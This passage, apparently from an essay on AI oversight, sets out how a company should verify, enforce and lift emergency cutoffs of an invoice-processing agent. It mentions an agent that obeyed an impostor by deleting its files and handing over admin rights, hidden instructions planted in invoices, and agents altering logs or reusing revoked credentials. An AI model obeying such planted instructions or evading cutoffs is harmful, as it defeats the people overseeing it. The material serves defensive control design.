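Perez proposes that every emergency order give its reasons, identify the activity to stop, and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The order would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. Expiry is a sensible limit on a government order against an unwilling company, but the invoice company's own cutoff should not expire, because the agent would get its access back if everyone forgot about it. A company should set a date for reviewing the cutoff and keep the agent off until somebody signs an approval to restore its access.

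### Checking that a stop order is genuine

A system that obeys any plausible stop order gives an attacker an easy way to cause an outage. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The people and systems that control an agent's credentials should therefore check and carry out the order without involving the agent.

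They need to check two things separately: who sent the order, and whether that person may order this particular step. A bookkeeper at the invoice company might send the bank a genuine request to block every payment, including salaries, without having the authority to do so. The company can give each intervention owner a list of the people who may give orders and what each may order. Every order should then contain:

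- the agent, credential or account to stop, and the exact action to take;
- the reason, and the sender's authority for giving the order;
- the time it takes effect and the date for reviewing it;
- a unique number, so that nobody can reuse an old order;
- a digital signature made with a key that no agent can reach.

If the signing system is down, the recipient should call the sender back on a number agreed in advance. A familiar voice isn't enough, since software can imitate voices. An email from the company's own mailbox isn't enough either, because the invoice agent can use that mailbox. If an order is purportedly from a government, the company should call the agency on a number the company already has and ask which law the order relies on.

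Checking takes time, and sometimes the recipient should act first. Let q be the probability that the order is genuine, H the harm the agent would do during the check, and C the cost of carrying out a false order. Acting first is better when qH > (1 − q)C, which is the same as:

q > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose the check takes ten minutes and a dangerous agent does $100,000 of harm a minute, so H is $1 million. If wrongly suspending one agent costs $20,000, the recipient should act before checking whenever the order has more than a 2% chance of being genuine. If wrongly withdrawing the whole model costs $2 million, the chance has to exceed 67%. So a recipient can suspend one agent on a doubtful order, but should usually verify an order to withdraw the whole model before acting. An impostor could exploit this by calling every day, so after one or two false orders the recipient should insist on verification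 even for suspending a single agent.

An order to restore access needs stricter checks than an order to stop. A false restoration order could give a dangerous agent its credentials back, while briefly delaying a genuine one usually means only some lost work. The company could require two people to sign any restoration order, using accounts the agent can't reach.

### What to preserve

The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to keep the model's weights and operating records would suit a model provider. The invoice company doesn't have the weights, so it should record which model and version the agent was using and ask the provider to keep its logs. It also needs to preserve:

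- the agent's instructions, stored memory and task list;
- the invoices and messages it read before the trouble began, in case one contained hidden instructions;
- logs from the bank, email service and accounting system, which the agent is less able to alter than its own;
- the issuers' records of its credentials and any it passed to sub-agents;
- the cutoff orders, with the times at which people gave them and each service confirmed them.

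Revoking an agent's credentials can preserve evidence that ending its process would destroy. Once the services refuse the agent, staff can pause its program and copy its working memory, which would be lost if they ended it. Perez warns that cutting the power may also corrupt the logs. But saving evidence shouldn't delay the cutoff, and staff should stop an agent that could damage its own machine as soon as they can. The copies may contain valid passwords and keys, so the company should store them where no agent can read them.

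Somebody also has to make sure the agent stays stopped. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, which then slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. An administrator who finds an unexplained block at a gateway might similarly remove it without knowing that it is keeping an agent stopped. Each block should include the number of the order that imposed it and the name of the person who may lift it.

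### When service may resume

Aviation has the clearest rules for returning a stopped system to service. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the order 20 months later. Each aircraft needed the corrections the regulator had specified before it could fly again. In 2013 the regulator had let the Boeing 787 fly again once operators had modified its battery system. In both cases, the regulator wanted proof that the operators had removed the danger. Perez notes that neither grounding order set a return date or required investigators to finish their work first.

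Such proof is harder to get for an AI model, because nobody can test every invoice it might misread. The company can more easily test what the agent can do. "The bank refuses any payment from the agent to a new supplier" is therefore a better condition for resuming service than "the model is now safe", because staff can check it with a harmless order. Such a condition also allows the agent to resume limited service before anyone fully understands the cause.

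Before the agent returns to service, the company should give it a new identity, key and certificate, because reactivating the old key would also restore access for anyone who had copied it. The company should leave the old credentials revoked and watch for attempts to use them. Sub-agents need new delegated tokens too. The saved task list should not restart automatically, since some invoices may already have gone out and others may have caused the trouble.

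The order of return could be:

| What returns | Condition | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| People and programs that were never the target, such as payroll | They have credentials that the agent can't use | The person on duty |
| Reading invoices and purchase orders | Staff have found the cause or closed the route by which it did harm, and the agent runs from a clean copy | The agent's owner and a security specialist |
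| Drafting payments for an employee to approve | A week of reading without an unexplained request | The accounts manager |
| Paying existing suppliers, up to a limit | A month of drafts without a serious error, and a successful cutoff drill with the new credentials | The finance director and a security specialist from outside the agent's team |
| Adding suppliers or changing account numbers | A separate decision, which may be never | The same two people |

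The waiting times are only examples, since an agent that handles a thousand invoices a day produces useful evidence much faster than one that handles ten. Any unexplained action should send the agent back to the previous step, and an attempt to use a revoked credential should stop it again until somebody has traced the attempt.

The people who approve an agent's return should rely on the services' records and their own tests. The agent's account of what went wrong is not sufficient evidence, and neither is the judgement of another agent running on the same model. The agent's owner can explain what the work requires but shouldn't be the only approver, since the owner has the most to gain from restarting it.

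Users who did nothing wrong shouldn't have to wait for all this. If the company suspended all four invoice agents because of one bad invoice, the other three can return once staff establish that they never read it or weren't affected by it. Someone other than the person who ordered the cutoff should review requests to restore service, and the company should give that reviewer a few hours to answer. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request should go to someone more senior. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, silence would count as a refusal, which protects against a hasty restoration but lets an official prolong a mistake by doing nothing.
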